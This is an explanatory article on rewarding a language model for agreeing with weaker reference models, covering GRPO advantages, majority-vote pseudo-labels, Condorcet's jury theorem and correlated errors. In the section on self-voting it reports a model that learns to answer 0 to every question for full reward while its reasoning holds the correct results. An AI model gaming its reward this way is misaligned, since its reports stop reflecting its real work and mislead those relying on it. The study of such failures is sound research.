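# Rewarding a stronger language model for agreeing with weaker ones, and whether this caps it

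## How a language model is trained by agreement with other models

Training by agreement is a way to improve a language model on questions that come without correct answers. The model being trained (the policy) and other models (the references) answer the same question, and the policy receives a reward when its answer matches theirs. Researchers mostly apply the method to mathematics, science and other subjects where a program can compare two short answers. If the references are less capable than the policy, they may be wrong on questions the policy gets right, and the reward then goes to the wrong answer. This suggests that the policy's accuracy is capped at the accuracy of the answer most references give. Whether this cap is real depends on how the reward changes the policy and on what "less capable" means.

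### Rewards for answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning lets a model act, scores what it did, and makes well-scored behaviour more likely. For a language model, the act is a written answer, usually some step-by-step reasoning followed by a final result. If the question comes with a known correct answer, or label, a program can extract the final result, compare it with the label, and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program ignores the reasoning. Getting final results into a form it can compare takes preparation. For *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University used a language model to rewrite competition problems so that each answer was an integer. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the answer to the rewritten problem was a + b +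 c.

Labels of this kind are scarce for hard questions, partly because of cost and partly because human expertise is limited. In *TTVS*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) point to clinical diagnostics and aerospace engineering as fields where expert answers are expensive and slow to collect. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) expect reliable labels to become infeasible as models reach or pass human expertise in specialized subjects. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that to become superhuman, a model has to train on questions whose solutions people may not know.

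### Votes, pseudo-labels and the agreement reward

The usual substitute for a label is a vote. The same model answers a question many times, with some randomness in its sampling, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. This helps because a question of this sort has one right answer and many wrong ones, so wrong answers tend to differ from one another. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a model with 7 billion parameters solved 51.7% of MATH, a collection of competition problems, with a single answer per problem, and 60.9% with a vote over 64 samples.

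Wrong answers can also agree with each other. If a misleading question leads half of a model's samples to the same wrong answer while 30% reach the right one, the vote selects the wrong answer, and drawing more samples only makes that outcome more certain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this error from the chance error of a small sample. More samples reduce chance error, but a wrong underlying majority is generally undetectable without outside supervision. According to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most frequent answer is especially likely to be wrong on complex reasoning tasks, which are also the tasks most likely to lack labels.

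A pseudo-label is an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. Put the winner of a vote in the place of the label, and the verifiable reward becomes the agreement reward:

r = 1[answer = consensus answer]

The expression equals 1 if the equality in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With several reference models, the consensus answer is the one most of them give; with only one, it is the most frequent answer among that model's samples. An answer that matches a wrong consensus gets the same reward as one that matches a correct consensus.

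### One training step

Most experiments with agreement rewards update the model using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. One step on one question works as follows.

1. The policy produces a group of answers to the question, 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DAPO*.
2. A program gives each answer its reward, r_i.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each r_i.
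4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the answer's advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).
5. An update to the policy's weights raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one.

Every token (word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, so when the result matches, training also makes the reasoning that led to it more probable, even if that reasoning was unsound. To keep the update small, clipping limits how much one step can gain by changing a token's probability, and many versions add a penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the policy. The GRPO literature also calls that copy a "reference model", although in most versions it does not vote on answers or affect the reward.

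If two answers in a group of eight match the consensus, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each matching answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six has −0.58. If six match, each match has an advantage of +0.58 and each miss has −1.73. In general, when a share p of the group matches, a match has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a miss has −√(p/(1 − p)), so matches are reinforced more strongly the rarer they are. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions on which the scores barely vary.

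If all eight answers match the consensus, or none does, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward produces no update. *DAPO* discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of questions with mixed scores. Adding this step to the system raised its result on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, from 42% to 50%. An agreement reward can therefore move a policy toward the consensus answer, right or wrong, only if the policy already gives that answer in some of its samples.

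### Who casts the votes

The policy, which is the model being trained, can also supply the votes itself, so no other model is needed. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) called this test-time reinforcement learning because it trained models directly on a benchmark's questions, without the answers. The policy answered each question 64 times, the most frequent answer became the pseudo-label, and 32 of the samples were used in the update. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. Single answers from the trained model also beat the starting model's majority vote on every benchmark in the comparison, so that vote did not cap performance. One reason is that TTRL takes a new vote at every step, so the pseudo-labels improve as the policy does.

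The gain on AIME seems odd at first because only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain it by what they call a "lucky hit". A wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 as long as it differs from the pseudo-label, even when the pseudo-label is also wrong. The untrained model's answers were so scattered that the most frequent one made up just 16.6% of the total, so 92% of the rewards were the ones a true label would have given. That figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because most of those correct rewards are zeros for wrong answers. Whenever the pseudo-label is wrong, every reward of 1 in the group goes to a wrong answer, and if only a few answers match the pseudo-label, GRPO strongly reinforces each of them.

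Over repeated rounds of training, a popular wrong answer earns the reward, becomes more probable, and wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this cycle round by round. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) analyze a simplified setting with one right answer and one wrong one. They show that self-voting drives the policy's probability of being right to 1 if it starts above one half, and to 0 if it starts below.

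Experiments with self-voting have had the same result. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this reward on the 17,398 problems of the DAPO collection. Accuracy on held-out competition problems at first rose about as fast as it did with true labels, peaked between 400 and 600 steps, and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) prints two answers from a smaller model in this condition. One question concerns a sucrose solution and the other the top speed of a wheel. The correct results, 68.4 g and τ₀/k, appear in the model's reasoning, but it gives 0 as its final answer to both questions and receives the full reward each time.

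He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with every reward they tried that was based on the model's own outputs. By their analysis, such training strengthens the model's existing preferences, so whether it helps or hurts depends on whether the model's initial confidence tracks correctness. The collapse did not occur with very small training sets. Better vote counting can reduce the damage, but the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

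*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes the pseudo-labels from the votes of a slowly updated copy of the policy, rather than from the policy itself. After each training step, the method mixes a small share of the policy's current weights into the copy, and this share shrinks as training goes on. A bad habit that the policy has just picked up therefore doesn't immediately carry over into the pseudo-labels. (A second variant has no copy and uses the policy's vote on a paraphrased question as the pseudo-label for the original, and vice versa.) With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base, training with the slow copy led to 53.5% on a set of AMC competition problems, compared with 49.1% for self-voting and 54.2% for true labels. With the 4-billion-parameter version, the slow copy was only slightly better than self-voting, at 45.9% compared with 45.3%. Because the copy comes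 from the policy, it also shares any errors the policy had before training began, and delaying its updates does not remove them.

A model that grades itself reinforces its own errors, which is a reason to take the vote from a separately trained model, as Yang and colleagues do. A model with different weights and a different training history makes some of its mistakes on other questions, so its vote can contradict the policy's answer when the policy is confidently wrong. But the separate model may be less capable than the policy, which raises the concern that training on its votes caps the policy's ability.

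### Two senses of "weaker"

A reference model can be weaker than the policy overall, meaning that it is less accurate on average across a set of questions. It can also be weaker on a given question, meaning that it is right less often when both models answer that question repeatedly. GRPO scores answers one question at a time, so the models' average accuracies do not determine how a single training step changes the policy.

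Yang and colleagues use an artificial case to show that two models with the same average accuracy can differ widely on individual questions. One model is right with probability 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.2 on the rest, and the other has the same probabilities the other way round, so both average 55%. If instead the policy has the 0.9 on 60% of the questions and the reference has it on the other 40%, the policy averages 62% and the reference 48%. The reference is then clearly the weaker model by average accuracy, the usual measure, but on 40% of the questions it is right 4.5 times as often as the policy.

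Real models complement each other less neatly, but they do differ. Yang and colleagues found that, before any training, exactly one of the two models in a pair from different families was right on 29–31% of problems. For two instances of the same model, whose answers differ only through random sampling, the share was 19–25%. Unless the gap in accuracy is as large as this share, the less accurate model must be the only one that is right on some problems. On MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.6% before training and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 49.6%, a gap of 9 points. If exactly one of them were right on 30% of those problems, Qwen alone would be right on 19.5% and Llama alone on 10.5%. How often the less accurate model alone is right depends on the models' error correlation, which is how far they tend to be wrong on the same questions.

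With voting, the policy's reward depends on the reference's most frequent answer rather than a typical one. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly in 60% of its samples and the reference in only 40%. If the reference's wrong answers are scattered, with none making up more than 10% of its samples, a vote over 64 samples almost always gives the right pseudo-label, and the policy can learn from a model that is worse than itself at that question. If the reference's wrong answers are all the same, the vote is wrong more than 90% of the time.

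## Why the reward pulls a stronger model down to its references

If the policy is right on a question and the consensus is wrong, the agreement reward scores the policy's answer as an error. The cap argument extends this from single questions to the policy's overall accuracy, which requires several further assumptions.

### The argument in five premises

1. The reward is highest for the consensus answer.
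2. The consensus is right less often than the policy.
3. The policy learns what the reward favours and nothing more.
4. The references do not improve during training.
5. Every question carries the full reward.

A policy that learns exactly what the reward favours gives the consensus answer to every question. If the references don't change, the consensus is no more accurate at the end of training than at the start. The policy started out more accurate than the consensus, so the premises imply that training lowers its accuracy to the consensus's level, rather than just capping it.

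The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks a policy can outgrow weaker references has to reject at least one premise. Each is open to doubt. Several weak models can be right more often as a group than the policy, even if each is worse than it. Training on one question also changes the policy's answers to others, so it may learn something that no single pseudo-label contained. The references can train alongside the policy. A trainer can also shrink or withhold the reward where the references are unsure, or replace the reward for matching them with one that is highest for some other answer.

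### An example with 100 questions

Suppose the policy and the consensus answer the same 100 questions, with these invented results:

| | Consensus right | Consensus wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy right | 58 | 22 | 80 |
| Policy wrong | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

If the policy learns to imitate the consensus completely, it gains 7 correct answers and loses 22, so its score drops from 80 to 65. Nothing changes on the 58 questions that both get right. On the 13 that both get wrong, the policy may swap one wrong answer for another.

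The amount of disagreement in this table is realistic. Yang and colleagues sorted 500 MATH problems into the same four cells for pairs of models before any reinforcement learning, using one answer per model rather than a vote. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were both right on 42.0% of the problems and both wrong on 28.6%, and only one of them was right on the other 29.4%. They gave the same wrong answer on only 1.8% of the problems, while two samples from Qwen2.5-7B gave the same wrong answer on 5.2%.

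The table is also slightly favorable to the consensus. If the consensus's errors were independent of the policy's, the consensus would be right on 13 (65%) of the 20 questions the policy misses. It is right on only 7, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. Cohen's κ measures this error correlation. It is 0 if two models are right and wrong together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always are. The invented table has a κ of 0.29, slightly below the range of 0.31 to 0.58 that Yang and colleagues measured for twelve pairs.

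In general, let a be the number of rewarded questions that only the policy gets right, and b the number that only the consensus gets right. Complete imitation changes the policy's score by b − a. This is also the consensus's score minus the policy's on the rewarded questions, because questions that both get right add equally to both scores. Complete imitation therefore helps only if the consensus is more accurate than the policy *on the rewarded questions*, whatever its accuracy on the others. If a trainer could remove 16 of the 22 questions that only the policy gets right and keep the 7 that only the consensus gets right, imitation would raise the policy's score from 80 to 81. Abstention is an attempt to find those 16 without labels.

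The policy may also imitate the consensus only partly. If it adopts a share s of the consensus's 7 corrections and a share t of its 22 errors, its score changes by 7s − 22t. It could therefore gain from a consensus less accurate than itself, but only if it adopted corrections at more than 22/7, or about 3.1, times the rate at which it adopted errors. Whether training is that selective depends on how an update treats answers the policy is already sure of.

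### The reward within one group of answers

In the table, only the policy is right on 22 questions, meaning that its usual answer is right, though some of its samples may still be wrong. If the policy produces eight answers to one of these questions, and six are right while two give the same wrong answer as the consensus, the two wrong answers get a reward of 1 and the six right ones get 0. GRPO then gives each right answer an advantage of −0.58 and each wrong one +1.73. The update makes the six correct solutions, including their reasoning, less probable and the two incorrect solutions more probable.

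| Right answers | Answers matching the wrong consensus | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 7 | 1 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |

In the last row, all eight answers are right and all get a reward of 0, so the policy isn't updated. This partly protects a confident policy from a wrong consensus, though less so in larger groups. If the policy gives the right answer 95% of the time and the consensus's wrong answer otherwise, 66% of groups of eight contain only right answers, but only 4% of groups of 64 do. At 99%, the figures are 92% and 53%.

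Confidence also blocks useful corrections. On the 7 questions where only the consensus is right, the policy can learn the right answer only if some of its samples already contain it. The policy therefore benefits from being confident where it is right and hesitant where it is wrong. It then learns a larger share of the corrections than of the errors, so it loses fewer than 15 questions or even gains some.

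Image classifiers can also be penalized for correct minority answers. In *Multi-Agent Learning with Cooperation-Driven Optimization Dynamics*, Ketcha Kouakep, Uann and Carletti (2026) trained groups of small image classifiers partly on the true labels and partly on the group's majority prediction. They point out that when enough classifiers are wrong, the majority term penalizes those that predicted the correct class. But their formula multiplies the majority term by each classifier's error on the true label, so the group's pressure on a classifier weakens as that error shrinks. An agreement reward has no true label, so it can't weaken the pressure in this way.

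### What repeated training does to one question

The group of eight shows a single update. We can see where many updates lead in the simplified setting of Yang and colleagues, where a question has one right answer and one wrong one. Let p be the probability that the policy answers correctly, K the number of answers it samples, and C the number of correct answers among them. The derivation leaves out clipping and the penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the policy.

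1. If the consensus is right, the C right answers get a reward of 1. If it is wrong, the other K − C answers do. The standard deviation of the rewards is √(C(K − C))/K in both cases.
2. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by this standard deviation to get the advantages.
3. The update acts on the log-odds of a right answer, ln(p/(1 − p)). When the log-odds rise slightly, the log-probability of a right answer rises at a rate of 1 − p and that of a wrong answer falls at a rate of p.
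4. Multiplying each answer's advantage by its rate and averaging over the group gives a push on the log-odds of +√(C(K − C))/K if the consensus is right and −√(C(K − C))/K if it is wrong.

The push is strongest, at 0.5, when half of the answers are right. It is 0.43 when six of eight are, and zero when all or none are. Now let V be the probability that the reference's vote comes out right, and η the learning rate. Averaged over the random samples, p changes at the rate

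dp/dt = η · p(1 − p) · E[√(C(K − C))/K] · (2V − 1)

where E stands for the average over C. As long as p lies strictly between 0 and 1, every factor except the last is positive, so the sign of 2V − 1 alone decides the direction. In the method that Yang and colleagues propose, two models train each other and V changes as they learn. If the reference is fixed, V is a constant, and p moves steadily toward 1 if V is above one half and toward 0 if it is below.

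The policy's own accuracy doesn't affect which way training moves it. Suppose a policy is right 90% of the time on a question and a fixed reference is right 40% of the time. Training on votes among its own answers would take the policy to 100%, but training on the reference's votes takes it to 0%. A policy that is right only 10% of the time goes to 100% if the reference is right 60% of the time. In this model, the policy learns the reference's majority answer to each question, which is why the policy in the table falls from 80 to 65.

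The policy's ability does affect the speed. For large groups, the average in the formula approaches √(p(1 − p)), so the speed is proportional to (p(1 − p)) to the power 3/2, which is 0.125 at p = 0.5, 0.027 at 0.9 and 0.001 at 0.99. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for GRPO with a perfect grader. Its solution of the equation, with the sign reversed for a consensus that is always wrong, implies that a policy starting at 0.99 takes 3.7 times as long to fall to 0.5 as one starting at 0.9. High confidence delays the loss but does not prevent it unless p is exactly 1. The policy doesn't move at p = 0 either, and wouldn't even with perfectly correct labels.

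Rad and colleagues also give a more general condition for graders that make mistakes. They define J as the probability that a right answer gets the reward minus the probability that a wrong answer does. Accuracy on a question rises toward 100% if J is positive, falls toward 0 if J is negative, and does not systematically rise or fall if J is zero. With only two possible answers, J equals 2V − 1. They tested the condition by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on Python programming tasks with artificially corrupted rewards. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below.

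Real questions have many possible wrong answers, and the policy's wrong answers do not always match a wrong consensus. Suppose they match it with probability m. If the vote is wrong every time, a right answer never gets the reward and a wrong one gets it with probability m, so J is −m. Scattered errors in the policy's answers therefore slow the decline but do not reverse it, and the policy stays where it is only if m is zero.

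The main weakness of this analysis is that it treats each question in isolation. All questions share the model's weights, so an update on one can change the answer to another. Wang and colleagues tracked which MATH-500 problems two models solved while training on their own votes. Both models came to solve some problems that their initial vote had got wrong, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the initial vote is not a strict upper bound. They suggest that shared ways of reasoning carried over between related problems, which would contradict the premise that the policy learns only what the reward favours. But the votes also changed during training, so the experiment does not show whether the gains came from this transfer or from better labels. There were also losses, as one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, recovered only about 90% of the problems its initial vote had solved.

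### Random errors and systematic errors

The analysis of single questions also shows why the overall accuracy of the pseudo-labels is a poor guide to where training will end. Suppose 35% of them are wrong. If the errors are random, every question gets a right label 65% of the time and a wrong one 35% of the time. J is then at least 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 on every question, and the model predicts that the policy will eventually reach 100%, provided it initially gets each question right some of the time. If the consensus is instead always wrong on the same 35% of questions and always right on the rest, the policy ends at 65%, provided it gives each of the competing answers at least occasionally.

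Methods for noisy rewards mostly address random errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader by the rate at which it accepts wrong answers and the rate at which it rejects right ones. One of the paper's corrections uses both rates to compute a reward that equals the true reward on average. The other reweights the update and needs only the rate of wrongful rejections. Both improved results with artificial errors and with a real grader's errors. A consensus that is wrong on particular questions is harder to correct this way because its error rates differ from question to question. The trainer would have to know which questions it gets wrong, and the labels needed to find that out are missing.

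Taking more votes has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues analyze a question with two possible answers, where each sample from a model is right with probability ρ. The probability that a vote over n samples differs from the model's most likely answer is at most exp(−2n(ρ − ½)²), which shrinks exponentially as n grows. This limits the chance of a wrong pseudo-label when ρ is above one half, but when ρ is below one half the most likely answer is wrong, so it limits the chance of a right pseudo-label instead.

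| Chance that one sample is right | Wrong pseudo-labels with 11 votes | Wrong pseudo-labels with 63 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 5% |
| 40% | 75% | 95% |

In the second row, the factor 2V − 1 goes from −0.51 with 11 votes to about −0.90 with 63, so the policy moves away from the right answer roughly 1.8 times as fast. As the number of votes grows, the labels' error rate over a set of questions approaches the share of questions on which the reference is usually wrong, and more votes do not reduce that share.

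Wang and colleagues studied models that vote on their own answers, but for any single update the calculation also applies to a separate reference. In their experiments, increasing the number of votes from 16 to 32 and 64 made the labels fluctuate less and the gains steadier for a model that learned competition problems successfully. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's initial pseudo-labels on AIME 2025 were almost all wrong, and training reinforced them until its accuracy fell to zero. A fixed reference would not become more consistent in its errors during training, but it would not correct any of them either.

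### Rewarding likelihood instead of matches

A vote discards some of the information in the reference's samples. An answer that appears in 30% of them but loses the vote gets a reward of 0, the same as an answer that never appears. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) uses a graded reward instead. The policy writes a response, and a second model, the verifier, computes the probability of each token in it. More probable responses get higher rewards. The verifier doesn't write its own answer, so the method also works for open-ended requests, where two good responses rarely match word for word.

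In its simplest form, the reward for a response y is log q(y), where q(y) is the probability the verifier assigns to it. If π is the policy's distribution over responses, the average reward is

E[log q(y)] = −KL(π‖q) − H(π)

The first term contains the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution is from the verifier's. The divergence is large when the policy often gives responses to which the verifier assigns low probability, and zero when the two distributions are identical. H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which measures how varied its responses are. Raising the reward therefore requires moving the policy closer to the verifier, making its responses less varied, or both.

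Because of the entropy term, and without some other restraint, a policy earns the highest average reward by always giving the verifier's most probable response. Suppose the verifier assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible responses. A policy that always gives the first response gets an average reward of −0.51, while one that matches the verifier's probabilities gets −0.90. The graded reward therefore has much the same effect as the vote, although the most probable full response need not contain the most frequent final answer. If the policy is right and the verifier's most probable response is wrong, the reward still moves the policy away from the right answer.

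GRPO also removes part of the grading, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only two different responses, the advantages are the same whether the verifier gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 or 0.99 and 0.01. In the group with six right answers and two wrong ones, the advantages would again be −0.58 and +1.73 if the verifier gave the wrong answer a slightly higher probability. The protection for a confident policy largely disappears with longer responses. Eight correct solutions in different words get eight different scores, so the policy is still updated toward the wording that the verifier scores highest.

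Gorbett and Shirazi trained small policies, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions for language models. They scored each token instead of each whole response, and they describe the connection between this token score and the KL divergence as heuristic. Two larger models judged the results on 805 prompts. The trained policies beat their starting versions in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win.

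These runs do not test whether a weaker verifier holds back a stronger policy, because the policies were moving toward a model that was better at the task. The paper's main text names gemma-3n-E4B-it as the verifier, which at about 4 billion parameters is larger than any of the policies. But an appendix names gemma-3-1b-it, which has 1 billion parameters and is larger than only the smallest policy. Even gemma-3-1b-it won 58% to 94% of the judged comparisons with the four starting policies it was compared with.

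A further experiment kept the policy fixed and changed the verifier. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the eight verifiers included one with random weights, the policy itself, and models from other families with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. Selected results:

| Verifier | Wins against the starting policy | Wins against the official instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 55.8% | 22.8% |
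| Qwen2.5-0.5B, the policy itself | 63.0% | 25.2% |
| gemma-4-E4B-it, the largest | 70.0% | 34.0% |

The random verifier contains no information about which responses are good, yet the policy still won 55.8% of comparisons with its starting version, so part of the gain does not come from information in the verifier. All trained verifiers did better than the random one, and larger ones did better than smaller ones in most cases. This fits the idea that the reward moves a policy toward its verifier, so the benefit depends on how good the verifier is.

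The smallest verifier, gemma-3-270m-it, comes closest to the situation in the cap argument, since it has about half as many parameters as the policy. It ranked last among the trained verifiers, but the policy trained with it still won about 59% of comparisons with its starting version. That is only a few points more than when the verifier had random weights. It is also unclear whether this verifier was weaker than the policy, because its developers had trained it to follow instructions, the skill under test, while the policy had only learned to predict text.

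One published response shows how likelihood and correctness can diverge. When asked for the capital of Australia, a policy trained with this reward correctly named Canberra but falsely added that it was the country's largest city and lay on the northern coast. The instruction-tuned model it started from had given only the name. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that a policy could drift toward the verifier's style or its most typical outputs. They did not observe this, but they trained for only one pass over 5,000 prompts. They also mention a penalty for moving away from the starting policy as a limit on such drift, but their listed settings give it a weight of zero.

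## When a panel of weaker models is more accurate than the policy

The cap argument's second premise is that the consensus is right less often than the policy. This can be false even if every reference is weaker than the policy, because a majority vote can be more accurate than any single voter.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The basic result goes back to the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet, who published it in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one option is correct. The theorem makes two assumptions:

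- **Competence:** every voter is right with the same probability, which is above one half.
- **Independence:** whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (for odd sizes) and approaches 1.

Suppose three references are each right 65% of the time, independently of one another. Their majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability 0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 0.275 + 0.444 = 0.718. The same calculation gives 76.5% for five references, 80.0% for seven and 82.8% for nine. A policy that is right 80% of the time would therefore gain almost 3 points by completely imitating the majority vote of nine such references.

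The voters must be competent, because adding ones that are usually wrong makes the majority less accurate, as does taking more samples from one such model. This requirement is looser with more than two possible answers, since the right answer only has to get more votes than any single wrong one, and it is much easier to satisfy than independence.

### Why separate models do not vote independently

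Models that never see each other's answers can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes are correlated when they have common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts or methods, even if no voter influences another. Language models share many such causes, including overlapping training text and sometimes a common base model.

Suppose 75% of questions are ordinary, and each reference gets them right 80% of the time. The other 25% are misleading, and each reference gets them right only 20% of the time. Average accuracy is again 65%, and the references' errors are independent within each kind of question. But a majority of three is now right 69.8% of the time, and a majority of nine 74.0%. Even an unlimited panel reaches only 75%, because it gets every ordinary question right and every misleading one wrong, so the 80% policy is more accurate than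 a panel of any size. The correlation between two references' errors in this example is 0.30, which is lower than most measured correlations.

The encyclopedia describes a tension between the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence. Looking at one kind of question at a time restores independence, but the competence assumption then fails for misleading questions. The encyclopedia therefore rejects the idea that very large groups become infallible.

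### A formula for panels with correlated errors

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derives formulas for how often a panel's consensus is right. They have four inputs:

- a, the average accuracy of the members;
- ρ, the average correlation between two members' errors;
- s, the shared-misconception rate, which is the probability that a member who is wrong gives the one wrong answer that also attracts other members;
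- M, the number of members.

Each question has its own probability p that a member answers it correctly. Liu draws p from a beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1, with mean a and parameters ak and (1 − a)k, where k = 1/ρ − 1. If ρ is close to zero, p is close to a on every question and the votes are nearly independent. If ρ is high, most questions are either easy for every member or hard for every member. A member that is wrong gives the attracting answer with probability s, and otherwise gives a wrong answer that no other member gives.

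The shared-error floor is the probability that all M members give the same wrong answer:

Floor = s^M × ∏ ((1 − a)k + j)/(k + j), with j running from 0 to M − 1

The product is the probability that every member is wrong, and s^M is the probability that, when every member is wrong, they all give the attracting answer. The panel is unanimous in these cases, so the errors can't be detected by looking for disagreement.

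For four references with a = 0.65, ρ = 0.47 and s = 0.5, the calculation runs as follows.

1. k = 1/0.47 − 1 = 1.128, and (1 − a)k = 0.395.
2. The probability that all four are wrong is 0.350 × 0.656 × 0.766 × 0.822 = 0.144. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.35⁴ = 0.015.
3. The probability that all four then give the attracting answer is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625.
4. The floor is 0.144 × 0.0625 = 0.009, or about 1 question in 110.

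With s = 0.8 instead, the floor is 5.9%.

The consensus is wrong much more often than the floor suggests, because a wrong answer can win without being unanimous. Liu's formula for accuracy adds up the cases in which the attracting answer gets no more votes than the right one. It counts ties as right, which slightly favors small panels. If a question has only two options, there is only one possible wrong answer, so s = 1. For references that are each right 65% of the time, the formula gives:

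| Number of references | Two options, independent errors | Two options, ρ = 0.47 | Open answers, ρ = 0.47, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 71.8% | 66.3% | 78.4% |
| 9 | 82.8% | 67.1% | 78.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 67.6% | 77.4% |

With two options, the correlation between references removes almost all the benefit of voting. The panel does much better with open answers, because half of the wrong answers are scattered across different options, but its accuracy peaks at 79.3% with four references, just below the policy's 80%. With an unlimited panel, the right answer wins only if p > (1 − p)s, where p is the chance that a reference answers the question correctly and s is the share of wrong answers that coincide. So p must be above one half with two options, and above one third when s is 0.5. On questions where p is below that threshold, adding references makes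 the panel more likely to choose the wrong answer.

Liu compared the formula's predictions with the accuracy of votes by four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) on seven benchmarks. To fit benchmarks with several popular wrong answers, he replaced the single rate s with a separate rate for each such answer. The predictions were off by 2.8 points on average. The largest error was on AIME 2025, where the formula predicted 53.1% and the panel scored 43.3%. The formula's inputs have to be measured on questions with known answers, so a trainer with no labels can take the vote but cannot calculate its accuracy. Liu estimates that a few hundred labeled questions are enough.

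### How correlated the errors are

Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between three Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different developers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, however, the Qwen models' errors were slightly less correlated than those of models from different developers (0.45 compared with 0.48).

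These correlations are far too high for a weak panel to be more accurate than the policy on two-option questions. By the formula above, even an unlimited number of reference models with 65% accuracy would outperform a policy with 80% accuracy only if the correlation were below about 0.13.

The shared-error floor varies more between benchmarks. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, OlympiadBench has olympiad math problems, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, mostly with ten options.

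| Benchmark | Questions on which all four models gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 0.4% |
| GSM8K | 1.4% |
| GPQA | 3.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 4.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.3% |

Liu describes the floor as near zero on competition mathematics and higher on science, where models share misconceptions. But OlympiadBench is also mathematics, and its floor is higher than GPQA's, so the subject explains only part of the difference. The format also matters, because wrong answers on MMLU-Pro have to come from a fixed list, so models give the same wrong answer more often.

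The GPQA figure comes from six questions out of 198. Liu inspected them and found that the panel was right on two, but the grader had failed to recognize the answer. One of the real errors was on a question about how many revolutions a particle makes in a synchrocyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. All four models counted the accelerating phase the same way and answered 2,500, but the correct answer is 3,536. Another is arguably a difference in units, since the models gave an energy per mole and the answer key had the same quantity per gram.

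Another reason to treat the floors with caution is that Liu's panel scored only 45.8% on MMLU-Pro. One of its four members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85.0% alone on a sample of the same benchmark in Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026). A gap this large suggests a problem with the prompts, length limits or grading. If a grader rejects a correct answer that all four models gave, it records a shared error that the models did not make.

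### What pairwise correlations leave out

Chen measured how often every model in a pool is wrong on the same question. No vote can be right on such a question, however it is weighted, because no model has given the right answer. On MATH-500, all 67 models in Chen's pool were wrong together on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could exceed 94.8% accuracy. A calculation from the pairwise correlations had predicted that all the models would be wrong together on 2.1% of problems.

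Answer options can hide questions that every model would otherwise get wrong. With the options visible, at least one model answered each GPQA question correctly. Chen then removed the options from 79 of the questions and had a panel of five language models grade the free responses. All the models being tested got 10 of the 79 wrong (12.7%). With a large pool of models and only four options, some model is likely to pick the right one by luck, but that doesn't help a vote.

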